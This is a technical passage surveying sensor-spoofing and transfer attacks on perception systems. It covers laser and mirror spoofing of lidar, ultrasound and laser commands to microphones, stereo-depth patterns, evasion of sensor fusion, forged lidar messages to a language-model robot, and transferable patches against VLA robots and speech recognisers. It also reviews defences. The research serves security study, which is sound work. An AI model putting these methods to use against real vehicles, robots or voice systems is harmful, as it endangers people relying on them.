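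## False sensor signals and cross-checks between sensors

In sensor signal injection, an attacker sends light, sound or radio energy into a sensor so that it records something false. Even a perfect model would then start from wrong data. When someone puts stickers on a stop sign, by contrast, the camera records the sign accurately and the model misreads it.

### How a false signal gets in

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Since the light has to travel to the object and back,

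distance = speed of light × delay / 2

A lidar receiver can't distinguish an echo of its own pulse from another laser pulse that arrives in the same short window. An attacker's pulse therefore adds a point to the lidar's map of the scene, and its arrival time sets the point's apparent distance. A difference of ten billionths of a second moves the point by 1.5 metres. Enough false points in the right arrangement look like a car or a pedestrian to the detector. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that act in the physical world, describes attackers who synchronise their laser with the victim's lidar to control this timing. The attack in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses only mirrors, which redirect the lidar's own pulses and can add an object to the scene or remove one.

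Automotive radar transmits a signal whose frequency changes steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitted frequency has changed, and the gap between the two frequencies shows how long the echo took. A radio signal that produces a suitable gap makes the radar detect an obstacle that isn't there. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), which reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, also lists radio attacks that hide real vehicles or falsify their speed.

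Strong light can saturate a camera's pixels, and patterned light can add shapes to the image. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes Phantom Menace, an attack of this kind on VLA robots that corrupts the image before any digital processing. Infrared light would be harder to notice because people can't see it, but Khan, Islam and Hasan point out that car cameras have filters that block most of it, so the attacker needs far more power, and too much power can saturate the sensor and make the false object less convincing.

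Microphones can record speech that nobody in the room hears. In DolphinAttack (2017), Zhang, Yan and colleagues varied the loudness of an ultrasonic tone in step with a spoken command. If the command is m(t) and the tone has frequency ω, the attacker plays

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(ωt)

An ideal microphone would pass on only this ultrasound, and the recogniser's first filter would discard it. Real microphones are slightly nonlinear, so their output also contains a small amount of the signal squared:

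s² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² · cos(2ωt)

The first term contains m, the command, at ordinary speech frequencies. The filter removes the second term, and the recogniser transcribes the first. Light Commands (2020), by Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, replaces the ultrasound with a laser whose brightness varies with the speech. The microphone responds to the changing light much as it does to changing air pressure.

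Sound can also disturb motion sensors. A typical small gyroscope measures rotation through the movement of a tiny vibrating mass, and sound at the mass's resonant frequency also moves the mass. Li and colleagues describe how a single tone can produce false gyroscope readings and how crafted echoes can falsify a distance measurement. False gyroscope readings matter most to a drone, which uses its gyroscope to stay level and will tilt itself if it corrects for a tilt that doesn't exist.

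In all these cases, the sensor's output shows how much energy arrived and when, but not who sent it. That principle applies to any machine with sensors, but the false signal has to suit the particular sensor. Ultrasound that becomes speech in a microphone has no effect on a lidar, and two lidars with different pulse timing need different false pulses. Many of the methods for optimising perturbations also become unnecessary. An attacker who can put a clear spoken command into a microphone doesn't need an adversarial example, because the recogniser only has to transcribe the command correctly.

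### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

Cars, drones and robots share a weakness because all three use stereo cameras. The error arises when software compares the two pictures, even though both are accurate and neither contains a false signal.

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. For each point in the left image, the software finds the same point in the right image and measures how far it has shifted. This shift, the disparity d, is larger for nearby objects, so the depth Z is

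Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. To find d, the software compares a small area of the left image with candidate areas in the right one and picks the disparity with the lowest matching cost, C.

On a repeating surface, several candidates look equally good. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write this as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

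where x is the pixel, s is the width of one repeat in the image and n is any whole number. If the repeats are a distance w apart on a surface that faces the camera, the two formulas together give the depths that the software may choose from:

possible depth = Z · B / (B + nw)

Suppose the stripes on an obstacle are half as far apart as the lenses. A match one repeat too low (n = −1) doubles the measured depth, and a match one repeat too high (n = 1) reduces it to two thirds. An obstacle 20 metres from a car would then appear at 40 metres or at about 13 metres. The proportions are the same at any distance, so a box one metre from a robot would appear at 2 metres or at about 67 centimetres.

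In September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, reported fine control over the measured depth of real obstacles with simple repeating patterns. They didn't need machine learning to design the patterns. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, an attacker could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The group also tested the attack on:

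- a second commercial camera, Intel's RealSense D435
- two conventional matching algorithms, BM and SGBM
- three learned models, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch
- SGM-DDC, a model that combines stereo images with lidar.

Researchers trace the weakness to how these stereo cameras sample pixels and correct the images during calibration. On a repeating surface, the right and wrong disparities match the two images almost equally well, so small differences introduced by these steps can probably determine which disparity the system selects.

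*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was. Half a second of this error could trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the attack was feasible at up to 40 kilometres an hour. The opposite error could be more dangerous, since a car may brake too late for an obstacle that its camera places 20 metres too far away.

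The pattern can cause errors even when it covers only part of the scene. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says the same errors can also happen without an attacker, for example with the regular stripes of a fence.

Plain repetition doesn't deceive every stereo system, though. Xing and colleagues tested it on RAFT-Stereo, a learned model that isn't among those in *Illusion of Depth*, and the model placed a patch of repeated texture 7 metres away at 7.1 metres. Adding vertical gaps between the repeats raised the estimate to 12.7 metres, and a grid of gaps raised it to 14.1. They then optimised the texture and the gaps together, aiming for a disparity of zero, which corresponds to infinite distance. The printed result deceived a RealSense camera, whereas an earlier attack with repeated textures had failed on both RAFT-Stereo and the RealSense when printed. The pattern's layout therefore strongly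 affects the attack, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues' success with simple patterns may depend on choosing the spacing well.

There is also less evidence for drones and robots than for cars. The University of Florida says that the weakness could affect them, but the behaviour tests it describes involve a vehicle. *Evaluation of the effect of optical illusion images on drone collision avoidance* (Kawaoka, Ebine and Mori, 2024) found that trick-art images caused errors in stereo depth estimation, and that in a simulator these errors put a drone at risk of hitting an obstacle. *DoubleStar* (2021) produces false depths with two lights instead of a pattern. One light looks brighter in the left image and the other in the right. The software matches the two as a single object and reports an obstacle close to the camera.

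Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective, so they propose one that uses the similarity scores from the matching step. If several disparities score almost equally well, this suggests that the surface repeats and that the depth estimate may be wrong. In conventional algorithms, the defence recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from selecting the wrong depth. The researchers also modified the learned models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the defence in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors. Rampazzi prefers this approach to training models on more troublesome patterns because it addresses the cause.

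However, detecting a doubtful depth does not reveal the correct one. The two images may not contain enough information to determine the depth inside the pattern, in which case the car needs another source for the distance.

### Combining independent sensors

Another sensor can provide a check on a false signal. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene, and Khan, Islam and Hasan distinguish two main designs.

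Early fusion combines the data before the system looks for objects. It uses a calibration matrix T, which describes how the sensors sit relative to each other, to project each lidar point into the camera image. It then extracts features from both and joins them:

fused features = [features of image ; features of (T · lidar points)]

A single network detects objects in the combined features. It can learn from both kinds of data together, but it needs a lot of computation and exact calibration.

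In late fusion, the camera and the lidar each have their own detector. The system projects the lidar's box into the image and pairs it with a camera box if they overlap enough:

area inside both boxes / area inside either box > τ

where τ is a threshold. This design is more modular, since engineers can replace one detector without retraining the other.

Requiring two sensors to agree makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to put false data into both, at the same place and almost the same time, to create an object that both detect. If the attack on each sensor works in 30% of attempts and the two successes are independent, both work in only 9%. The successes are not independent when a single object in front of both sensors can cause false readings in both.

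How easily an attack succeeds also depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree. If a car with two sensors reacts only to objects that both report, an attacker must deceive both to make it brake for nothing, but only one to hide a pedestrian. If it reacts to anything that either sensor reports, an attacker must deceive both to hide the pedestrian, but only one to make it brake. With three sensors and a majority vote, either attack requires deceiving two.

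Strict rules can cause problems even without an attacker, because sensors often disagree for harmless reasons. *Seeing is Deceiving* relies on this by using mirrors to create a lidar object that the camera doesn't see. The same mismatch occurs when a real obstacle is in the dark or something blocks the camera's view, so a car that dismissed every such object would miss real ones at night. A thermal camera could help there, but the University of Florida (2026) reported in March that Rampazzi's group had found thermal perception may be far less reliable and secure than people had assumed.

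Researchers recommend sensor fusion much more often than they test it. A review by Khan, Islam and Hasan covers 48 papers published between 2019 and 2025, selected from an initial 124. In 41 of the 48, the attack alters what goes into a sensor. Khan, Islam and Hasan count six papers that attack fusion in one part of their text and seven in another. Of the seven, three manipulate one sensor and four manipulate several in coordination. Other papers demonstrate a weakness in a single sensor and propose fusion as the remedy, without evidence that it would work against that attack. Only 15 of the 48 include real-world tests. Khan, Islam and Hasan attribute the gap in testing partly to practical obstacles. Synchronised attacks need expensive equipment, academics often have no access to commercial fusion software, and driving simulators don't model the physics of lasers and infrared light well enough.

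The few attacks on sensor fusion get past it in several ways. Zhu and colleagues, cited by Khan, Islam and Hasan, use reflective objects and adversarial patches that can interfere with camera, lidar and radar at once. Hallyburton and colleagues' "frustum attack" adds false lidar data that is consistent with an unaltered camera image. A box in an image fixes an object's direction fairly well but its distance poorly, so false lidar points placed nearer or farther in the same direction still agree with the camera.

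Khan, Islam and Hasan propose a third way, sending coordinated false signals to the camera and the lidar. In their simulation, they pasted a pedestrian into a street scene from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and added matching points to the lidar data. The model detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. This is weak evidence about fusion because the model, PointPillars, may have used only lidar data. They call it a fusion model here but list it elsewhere among lidar-only detectors. If the version they ran didn't use the camera image, the false lidar points alone caused the detection.

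Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested the same idea on 400 KITTI scenes and reported an attack success rate of 85.5%, counting a model error as a success. This test also simulated what the sensors would record if the physical attacks worked. A real attacker would have to get the infrared image through daylight, dust and the camera's filter, and time the lidar pulses precisely. The 85.5% is best read as the chance of deceiving this model once those steps have succeeded.

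### What serves as the second sensor elsewhere

Khan, Islam and Hasan leave robots out of their survey. They explain that road vehicles have a fairly standard combination of camera, lidar and radar, whereas robots and drones work in different surroundings with very different and sometimes simpler sensors. Many rely heavily on motion sensors and GPS, or on apparent motion in the camera image. This limit is reasonable, but it means the survey's conclusions about sensor fusion don't automatically apply to robots.

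A drone's fusion often combines two estimates of its position. In a simple form, the drone predicts its position p from its motion sensors, reads a position g from GPS, and weights them by their expected errors:

estimate = p + K · (g − p), with K = variance of p / (variance of p + variance of g)

If the prediction and the GPS reading are equally uncertain, K is 0.5, and a GPS reading that is wrong by 10 metres moves the estimate by 5 metres. If the variance of the prediction is four times that of the GPS reading, K is 0.8, and the same false reading moves the estimate by 8 metres. False GPS readings therefore move the estimate most when the prediction is already uncertain. According to *From bits to atoms*, motion sensors drift, and GPS signals are easy to imitate because they lack strong authentication. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a civilian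 drone that was hijacked with false GPS signals.

A robot arm's wrist and scene cameras share a weakness because both record visible light from the same table. Liu and colleagues exploited this by optimising a single patch for both views. The second camera would be more useful against a light aimed at only one lens, provided the robot can determine which image is wrong.

Touch is more independent, since a printed pattern can't imitate the force of an object against the gripper. A touch sensor could reveal that the gripper has closed on nothing. But it gives no information until the arm touches something, so it can't prevent the arm from moving to the wrong place or hitting a person on the way. These points follow from how the sensors work, which isn't enough to tell how often touch would stop an attack.

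For faces, the second channel is usually a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the sensor. It is mainly meant to stop presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a mask, photograph or recording. Laboratories test it with standard sets of such fakes. A depth sensor can reject a flat photograph. Near-infrared cameras gave similar protection against videos, because ordinary screens don't readily reproduce near-infrared images. Hu, Wang and Chang showed in *Red Bleed* that this protection depended on which displays were on sale. They used a customised display to defeat a widely used commercial face-authentication system designed for businesses.

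In *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) found a way to show two sensors different scenes. They attacked software that checks whether a photograph shows a real scene or only a screen or print. The software compares the colour image with a depth map from an infrared sensor, on the assumption that nobody can change one without the other. But an inexpensive optical filter can pass visible light and reflect infrared, so the colour camera records, say, a portrait on a monitor while the depth sensor measures a cardboard object. A face login that compares colour with infrared depth relies on a similar assumption, though they did not attack one.

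Ishizue and colleagues propose dual-pixel sensors as a replacement. These sensors, already found in some smartphones, capture colour and stereo images in the same kind of light, so the attacker's filter can no longer separate the two. In their tests, this defence detected every recaptured image and rejected no genuine ones.

A good second sensor has to observe the same object as the first but fail under different conditions, and these requirements can conflict. Using the same light helps prevent an attacker from showing a robot's two cameras different false scenes, but it also lets one patch deceive both. The more two sensors differ physically, the easier it may be to give each a separate false scene.

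A liveness check that looks for signs of life or depth would have accepted the people who wore Sharif and colleagues' adversarial glasses, because they were alive and three-dimensional. Comparing the face with a stored record in both infrared and colour might have worked better, because the printed pattern could look different in infrared, but that is a second identity check rather than a liveness check.

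For speech, the options are more microphones, a camera, or a sensor that the speaker wears. In a microphone array, a real voice reaches each microphone with a slightly different delay. A narrow laser beam hits only one microphone, so comparing the recordings could expose an attack like Light Commands, unless the beam is wide enough to cover them all. The array is less useful against DolphinAttack, because ultrasound reaches all the microphones, as other sound does, and the same nonlinearity in each one turns it into a speech signal.

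A camera can detect whether anyone's lips are moving, and a vibration sensor in an earphone or a pair of glasses can detect whether the wearer is speaking. A system could use either one to reject a command that comes from ultrasound, a laser or a loudspeaker while the user is silent. These checks are less reliable if the attacker plays a perturbation while the user is talking, because the lips move and the body vibrates as expected and only the transcript is wrong. A stricter check would compare the transcribed words with the lip movements or vibrations, but these carry less information about the words than the sound does.

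### False data that bypasses the sensor

All these cross-checks assume that the data come from the sensors. In a digital injection attack, the attacker feeds false data into a biometric system after the sensor, for example by supplying a prepared video as if it came from a phone's camera. The attacker shows nothing to the lens, so a test for presentation attacks, such as masks or screens, may find nothing wrong. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* (2026) describes a conference demonstration by Jake Moore of the security company ESET, and treats detecting presentation attacks and detecting injection attacks as separate tasks, both important.

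*RIPA* (2026) describes an equivalent attack on robots in which a language model chooses the movements. Software sorts 360 lidar distances into eight directions, takes the shortest distance in each, and turns the result into a written description for the model. The attacker's program publishes false lidar messages that override the real ones on the same internal channel. One version of the attack reports an obstacle in a single direction, another reports obstacles in every direction, and a third leaves one direction clear. In the third version, the clear direction did not outweigh the obstacles reported in all the others.

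Forging lidar messages in software doesn't require a laser, a line of sight or the right pulse timing. The same forged message works on any robot that accepts its format, even if the robots' lidars work differently. The obstacle for the attacker is getting access to the robot's software.

A second sensor can still expose the forgery if its data travel by a separate route, but not if the attacker controls the whole feed. An attacker who supplies the colour, depth and infrared images of a face can make them agree perfectly, which is harder to do with a physical mask. Asking the person to turn their head or read out a random number defeats a prepared recording, but not software that generates a suitable response in time.

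The more direct protection is for each sensor to sign its data cryptographically, so that the system can reject data from any other source. But a signature doesn't show that the data are true. A microphone would still sign a false command produced by a laser aimed at it, and a camera would still sign its picture of a mask.

| Attack | Where the false information enters | Can a second sensor reveal it? | Can signed sensor data stop it? |
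|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, recording or adversarial patch | in front of the sensor | yes, if it measures something the attacker hasn't imitated | no |
| Sensor signal injection | in the sensor | yes, if the signal doesn't affect it too | no |
| Digital injection | after the sensor | only if its own data are intact | yes, unless the attacker can also produce valid signatures |

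## Attacks built on one model and used on another

Optimising a perturbation takes either the target model's gradients or many trial runs on it, and an attacker often has neither. The usual way round this is to work on a surrogate model and then try the result on the target. With fₛ for the surrogate and fₜ for the target, an untargeted attack has two steps:

1. Find the δ that maximises L(fₛ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
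2. Submit x + δ to fₜ.

The search never uses the target model fₜ, so the attack works only if fₜ happens to make the same kind of mistake as the model the attack was built on. Transfer can also work in only one direction, so that examples built on model A fool model B but examples built on B don't fool A.

A surrogate can be a public model or one that the attacker trains. The attackers in *Devil's Whisper* (2020) built theirs by querying the target and used it against Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo. Building a surrogate this way takes many queries, as Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, and an attacker can't always make them.

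### Avoiding overfitting to the surrogate

A search that runs long enough on one surrogate model tends to exploit details that no other model shares. One way to prevent this is to use an ensemble, summing the losses of several surrogates so that a change that fools only one gains little. Each step then has to run every model, which takes a lot of computation.

Varying the input is cheaper. Before each step, the attacker shifts, resizes or otherwise alters x + δ at random. The calculation is much the same as in EOT, but here it prepares the perturbation for an unfamiliar model rather than an unfamiliar viewpoint. Momentum also helps, because it steadies the search by mixing each new gradient with the earlier ones:

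g ← μ · g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖

where μ sets how much of the old direction remains. The attacker then moves δ in the direction of g.

An attack can also target the surrogate's internal features, the vectors that its middle layers compute, instead of its output, as Liu and colleagues did with FastWAM. The last layers of two models may have little in common, especially if one outputs labels and the other movements, but their earlier layers may respond to the same patterns in the input. Some of these patterns are useful for the task but easy to disturb with a small change. A perturbation that disturbs one of them can affect every model that relies on it.

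### Why speech recognisers seemed safe

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues reported in 2021 that attacks failed to transfer between speech recognisers. This happened even when the two models had the same architecture, training data and random seed. In 2022, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated the cause in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. Earlier work, nearly all on image classifiers, had identified 11 factors that affect transfer, including model size, the number of output labels and how often the two models agree. These factors did not explain why transfer differed between images and speech.

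The researchers began with DeepSpeech, a full-size recogniser, and removed or changed one part at a time. No change raised targeted transfer above 0%, so they built a much smaller system, with about 250,000 parameters, to recognise the numbers one to nine in one-second recordings. They trained five copies identically and attacked each one, trying to turn every number into every other. They kept only the 4,050 examples that the attacked copy misclassified with more than 99% confidence, and tested each one on the other four copies. An example counted as a success on another copy if that copy also output the attacker's number, so the rates below refer to model errors.

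The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time, retrained five copies and repeated the attack.

| Version of the small recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| Flattened images instead of audio | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of hand-built sound features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of a recurrent network | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a sequence of characters | 99% |
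| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four numbers per recording instead of one | 4% |

The hand-built Mel-frequency features discard fine detail in the sound, and perturbations apparently exploit some of the detail that differs between copies. Without these features, transfer also fell as the search went on, from 65% after 50 iterations to 57% after 500, which suggests the later iterations were overfitting to the surrogate.

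The recurrent network, which carries information from one short frame of sound to the next, made a larger difference, and the form of the output had the largest effect. The original system assigns a character to every frame and then shortens the sequence, so "hhheelllo" becomes "hello". An attack transfers only if a model that was not used to build it also produces the right character in nearly every frame. When the system instead gave one label to the whole recording, almost every example transferred.

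Longer sequences would be expected to transfer less often if each word transfers independently. At a rate of 42% per word, all four words would transfer in 0.42⁴, or about 3%, of cases, close to the measured 4%. For a 15-word sentence, the English average according to Abdullah and colleagues, the same calculation gives about two in a million.

The researchers took pictures of handwritten digits, 128 pixels square, and fed them through the speech system as if they were sound. They laid the rows of each picture end to end to make a single line of 16,384 values, so pixels that had been directly above one another ended up 128 places apart. Of the adversarial examples made from these images, 19% transferred. This was a lower rate than for audio, so audio itself was not the obstacle. When the researchers trained an ordinary image classifier of the same size on handwritten digits, 100% of the adversarial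 examples transferred, so the 19% doesn't mean that images transfer badly.

The findings may not apply to full-size recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues also trained large recognisers without a recurrent network, on about 1,000 hours of speech, and none of the adversarial examples transferred. Removing the recurrent network had doubled the transfer rate in the small system, but it made no visible difference in a large one. The attack on the small system also had no fixed limit on loudness, which should have made it easier. The researchers concluded that real recognisers would probably remain robust to targeted transfer, because transcribing speech requires long sequences and large vocabularies.

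### Pretraining on unlabelled audio

Later that year, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) showed in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that this was wrong for a newer kind of recogniser, which learns in two stages. In self-supervised pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden parts of a large amount of audio without transcripts. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further, on a smaller set of recordings with transcripts. Wav2Vec2, HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM are models of this type.

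The attack used 85 recorded sentences of three to seven seconds. The attackers gave each one an unrelated target sentence of similar length, such as "What can this mean she said to herself". They optimized each perturbation for 10,000 steps against the summed losses of two surrogates, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, and kept the version that worked best on a third model, Data2Vec. They also left dropout on in the surrogates. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training, and here it gave the search a slightly different model at each step. The perturbation was 30 decibels quieter than the speech, which means it had about a thousandth of the speech's energy.

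They defined targeted success by words:

success = max(1 − word error rate between the transcript and y*, 0)

The score was between 50% and 81% on six unseen models that had been pretrained on audiobook recordings from the same sources as the surrogates. It was about 20% on two models with at least partly different pretraining data, and between 6% and 7.5% on four models without self-supervised pretraining. A score of 50% means that roughly half of the transcript matched the attacker's sentence, and half a command may be useless to an attacker. Preventing a correct transcript was much easier. The word error rate reached at least 100% on all eight pretrained models.

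One of the two models at about 20% was a version of WavLM, whose pretraining data included the surrogates' audiobooks and other speech. WavLM is also pretrained to handle added noise, which could have made it harder to attack regardless of the data it used.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Olivier and colleagues compared Wav2Vec2 models with and without it. The models trained from scratch made more transcription errors, so differences in accuracy could have been mistaken for an effect of pretraining. To control for this, the researchers included a pretrained model fine-tuned on only 10 hours of transcribed speech. Its word error rate was 11.1%, close to the 11.3% of a model trained from scratch. Perturbations built on a large pretrained surrogate scored about 43% on the pretrained model and 7% on the one trained from scratch, measured by character. Pretraining alone was not enough.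 Without dropout, the attack worked faster on the surrogate but no longer transferred, and models fine-tuned on 10 hours or less made poor surrogates.

Olivier and colleagues explain the result in two steps, starting with how precise the attacker's goal is. A classifier with 10 labels has 10 possible outputs, whereas there are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words. In an experiment with images, they tried to force the classifier's second, third and later choices as well as its first. The attack still worked on the surrogate in over 95% of cases, but the transfer rate fell from above 30% towards the 10% expected by chance. They then gave a speech attack the easier goal of making the transcript begin with "But". On small recognisers without self-supervised pretraining, this transferred in 18% of cases, compared with 0% for whole sentences in the 2021 experiments.

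Second, an attack with a precise goal depends on many features at once, so it transfers only if the two models share most of them. Training on transcription alone doesn't ensure this, because speech is redundant enough that one recogniser can rely on low frequencies and another on high ones, and both will be accurate. Predicting hidden audio requires a model to learn nearly everything about the sound, so two models that can do it should end up with similar features. Olivier and colleagues offer this second step as a hypothesis and did not measure how much the features overlap.

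### Commercial services and Whisper

Jin and colleagues used a pretrained speech model in a different way. Their surrogate was DeepSpeech2, the type of recogniser from which attacks had failed to transfer, but they added a second loss from a speech representation model such as WavLM:

total loss = L + β · [1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(x*))]

E gives the vectors from one layer of the representation model, x* is a recording of the attacker's sentence and β sets the weight of the new term. With this term, the attack pulls the altered audio towards the sound of the attacker's sentence as well as its transcript. Attacks using the lower layers, which represent basic properties such as the frequencies present, transferred better than those using the higher layers, which depend more on how each model was trained.

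The extra term raised the success rate of a standard attack from 12.5% to 38.5% on Alibaba's commercial service, from 26% to 62% on iFlytek's, and from 29.5% to 60% on Whisper-large-v3, an open model from OpenAI. An attack counted as successful if the model got more than half of the characters wrong, whatever the errors were. The perturbations were loud, with about an eighth of the energy of the speech, and the audio scored 1.7 out of 5 on an automatic quality test. The original attack was equally loud, so the gain comes from the added term. A comparison with plain noise would have shown how much of the remaining success was due to loudness alone.

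Other results on Whisper seem to conflict. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that attacks transfer substantially among self-supervised models that label each audio frame, such as Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, but hardly at all from them to Whisper-small. Whisper was trained on transcribed audio and writes its transcript piece by piece. Four black-box attacks in 12 configurations left Whisper-small's word error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of the normal 4%. Because all four failed, the paper attributes the poor transfer to Whisper's architecture.

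*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from Whisper-small to HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. Most of the attacks it compared also transferred poorly. The exception was its own attack, which alters the features of the speech rather than the waveform directly, then uses another network to turn them back into sound.

Transfer is much stronger when the target is a modified copy of the surrogate. Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attacked such copies using only the public original, without querying the copies. They tested two versions of Whisper, a version of Wav2Vec2 and a multilingual model called MMS, fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Perturbations at least 27 decibels quieter than the speech raised the copies' average word error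 rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The effect persisted after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech.

These attacks were untargeted, so they would ruin a transcript but not insert a command. Nafez and colleagues also developed a fine-tuning method that reduced the error rate under attack to 27.8. An early version of this defence trained the model only against perturbations built on the public original. It gave limited protection when the attackers used the same defence to fine-tune their own surrogate from that original, so an attacker can benefit from copying the private model's training method as well as starting from the same public model.

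### One patch for several robot models

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, applied the idea of shared features to robots. (They are not the group that tested the stop-sign stickers on detectors.) Their method, UPA-RFAS, optimises one patch on a single surrogate, OpenVLA, and assumes that the features of an unseen model are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's:

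zₜ(x) = zₛ(x) · A + e(x)

Here zₛ and zₜ are the vectors that the two models compute from the same image, A is a fixed matrix, and e is whatever the matrix fails to capture. If the patch changes e by no more than ε_E, then

shift in target ≥ σ · shift in surrogate − ε_E

where σ is the smallest factor by which A can shrink a vector. Suppose the patch moves the surrogate's vector by 10, σ is 0.5 and ε_E is 2. The target's vector must then move by at least 3. If σ is only 0.1, the formula gives −1, which guarantees nothing.

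Lu and colleagues fitted such a matrix and obtained an R² of about 0.65, so it accounts for about 65% of the variation in the target's features. This only partly supports the assumption. R² measures the average fit, whereas the guarantee depends on the direction that A shrinks most, and the patch could use that direction. A large shift in features also may not change the robot's movement.

The main loss pushes the patched image's features far from those of the clean image. Three additions are meant to help the patch transfer to other models. The first is a small, invisible perturbation that works against the patch during the search, so the patch must succeed on a harder version of the surrogate model. The second draws the model's attention from the objects to the patch. The third makes the patch's features resemble those of phrases such as "pick up" and "left" and differ from those of the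 actual instruction.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that the unseen models completed in simulation, with 400 attempts per figure. OpenVLA-oft is OpenVLA with a better fine-tuning procedure. It has four versions, one for each group of tasks, whereas OpenVLA-oft-w is a single model trained on all four groups. π0 has a different architecture and different training data.

| Target | Data used to train the surrogate | No patch | Best earlier patch | UPA-RFAS |
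|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | simulation | 98.25 | 41.25 | 5.75 |
| OpenVLA-oft-w | real robots | 98.25 | 65.00 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-oft | simulation | 97.00 | 60.75 | 43.50 |
| OpenVLA-oft | real robots | 97.00 | 84.50 | 61.50 |
| π0 | simulation | 92.00 | 88.50 | 86.00 |
| π0 | real robots | 92.00 | 89.00 | 83.50 |

When the surrogate was trained in simulation, the patch was nearly as effective against OpenVLA-oft-w as in a white-box test, where the robot completed 0.5% of its tasks. When the surrogate was trained on data from real robots, the patch lost much more of its effect: the robot completed 2.75% of tasks in the white-box test but 40.25% with OpenVLA-oft-w. The patch had little effect on π0 in either case. π0's success rate fell by 6 to 8.5 percentage points, not much more than the 4.8-point drop that a patch of random noise caused for OpenVLA in another of their tests.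 They did not report a random patch for π0, so optimising the patch may have contributed very little. A patch built on FastWAM reduced π0's success much further in Liu and colleagues' tests, but that patch lay under an object that the robot had to handle.

The shift in features accounts for most of the transfer. When Lu and colleagues removed the losses that produce that shift, OpenVLA-oft's success rate rose from 61.5% to 85.75%. Removing any one of the three additions raised it by no more than 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance with 400 attempts. Patch size also had a large effect. The success rate was 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image and 20.75% with one covering 10%.

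On a real robot, the patch made every attempt fail in three tasks, each run three times. These are failures of the whole system, but the test was small and did not include an unoptimised patch for comparison.

Yang and colleagues attacked π0 and RDT with a patterned ball and report a "transfer rate" of about 82%, meaning the share of the effect that remained when they moved from simulation to a real robot. They optimised the ball on both models, so their attack shows that one object can disrupt two quite different robots, but not that an attacker could build it without access to the models.

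### Matching embeddings in an unseen model

A face-recognition system compares two vectors from the same model, which changes what has to transfer. The attacker doesn't know the stored vector and couldn't use it on the surrogate anyway, because the two models may use different coordinates. With a photograph p of the person to impersonate, the attacker can minimise

1 − cos(fₛ(x + δ), fₛ(p))

on the surrogate and hope that fₜ(x + δ) and fₜ(p) are close too. Only the angle between the vectors counts. If the target's vectors were an exact rotation of the surrogate's, every similarity would be the same in both models, even though no individual number in the vectors matched.

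Surrogates are easier to find for face recognition than for sign classification. To push a sign classifier towards a chosen label, the attacker normally needs a surrogate that has that label. A public face network can compare people who were never in its training data, so it can serve as a surrogate for a system with a different list of users. Impersonating one person is also a much less precise goal than making a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence. By Olivier and colleagues' argument, impersonation should therefore transfer better, and avoiding recognition should be easier still.

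The acceptance threshold makes an attack harder to transfer. Suppose both models accept a similarity above 0.5, and the attacker stops the search at 0.52 on the surrogate. If the similarity is 0.1 lower on the target, the attack fails. Continuing to 0.7 leaves room for the difference but gives the search more time to overfit to the surrogate. In identification, the altered face usually has to be closer to the chosen person than to everyone else on record, which gets harder as more people are added.

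In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021), Xiao, Gao and colleagues dealt with overfitting by using a face-generating network to restrict the patch to face-like patterns. Different recognition models are more likely to treat such patterns alike.

Evidence on commercial services can be misleading. Abdullah and colleagues cite *Fawkes* (2020) when they name face recognition among the systems that transfer exposes to attack, but *Fawkes* doesn't show that someone could deceive an existing system at a checkpoint. It alters photographs that people post online, so that a company training on them learns a false likeness. The method relies on different models having similar features, but it works by tampering with training data.

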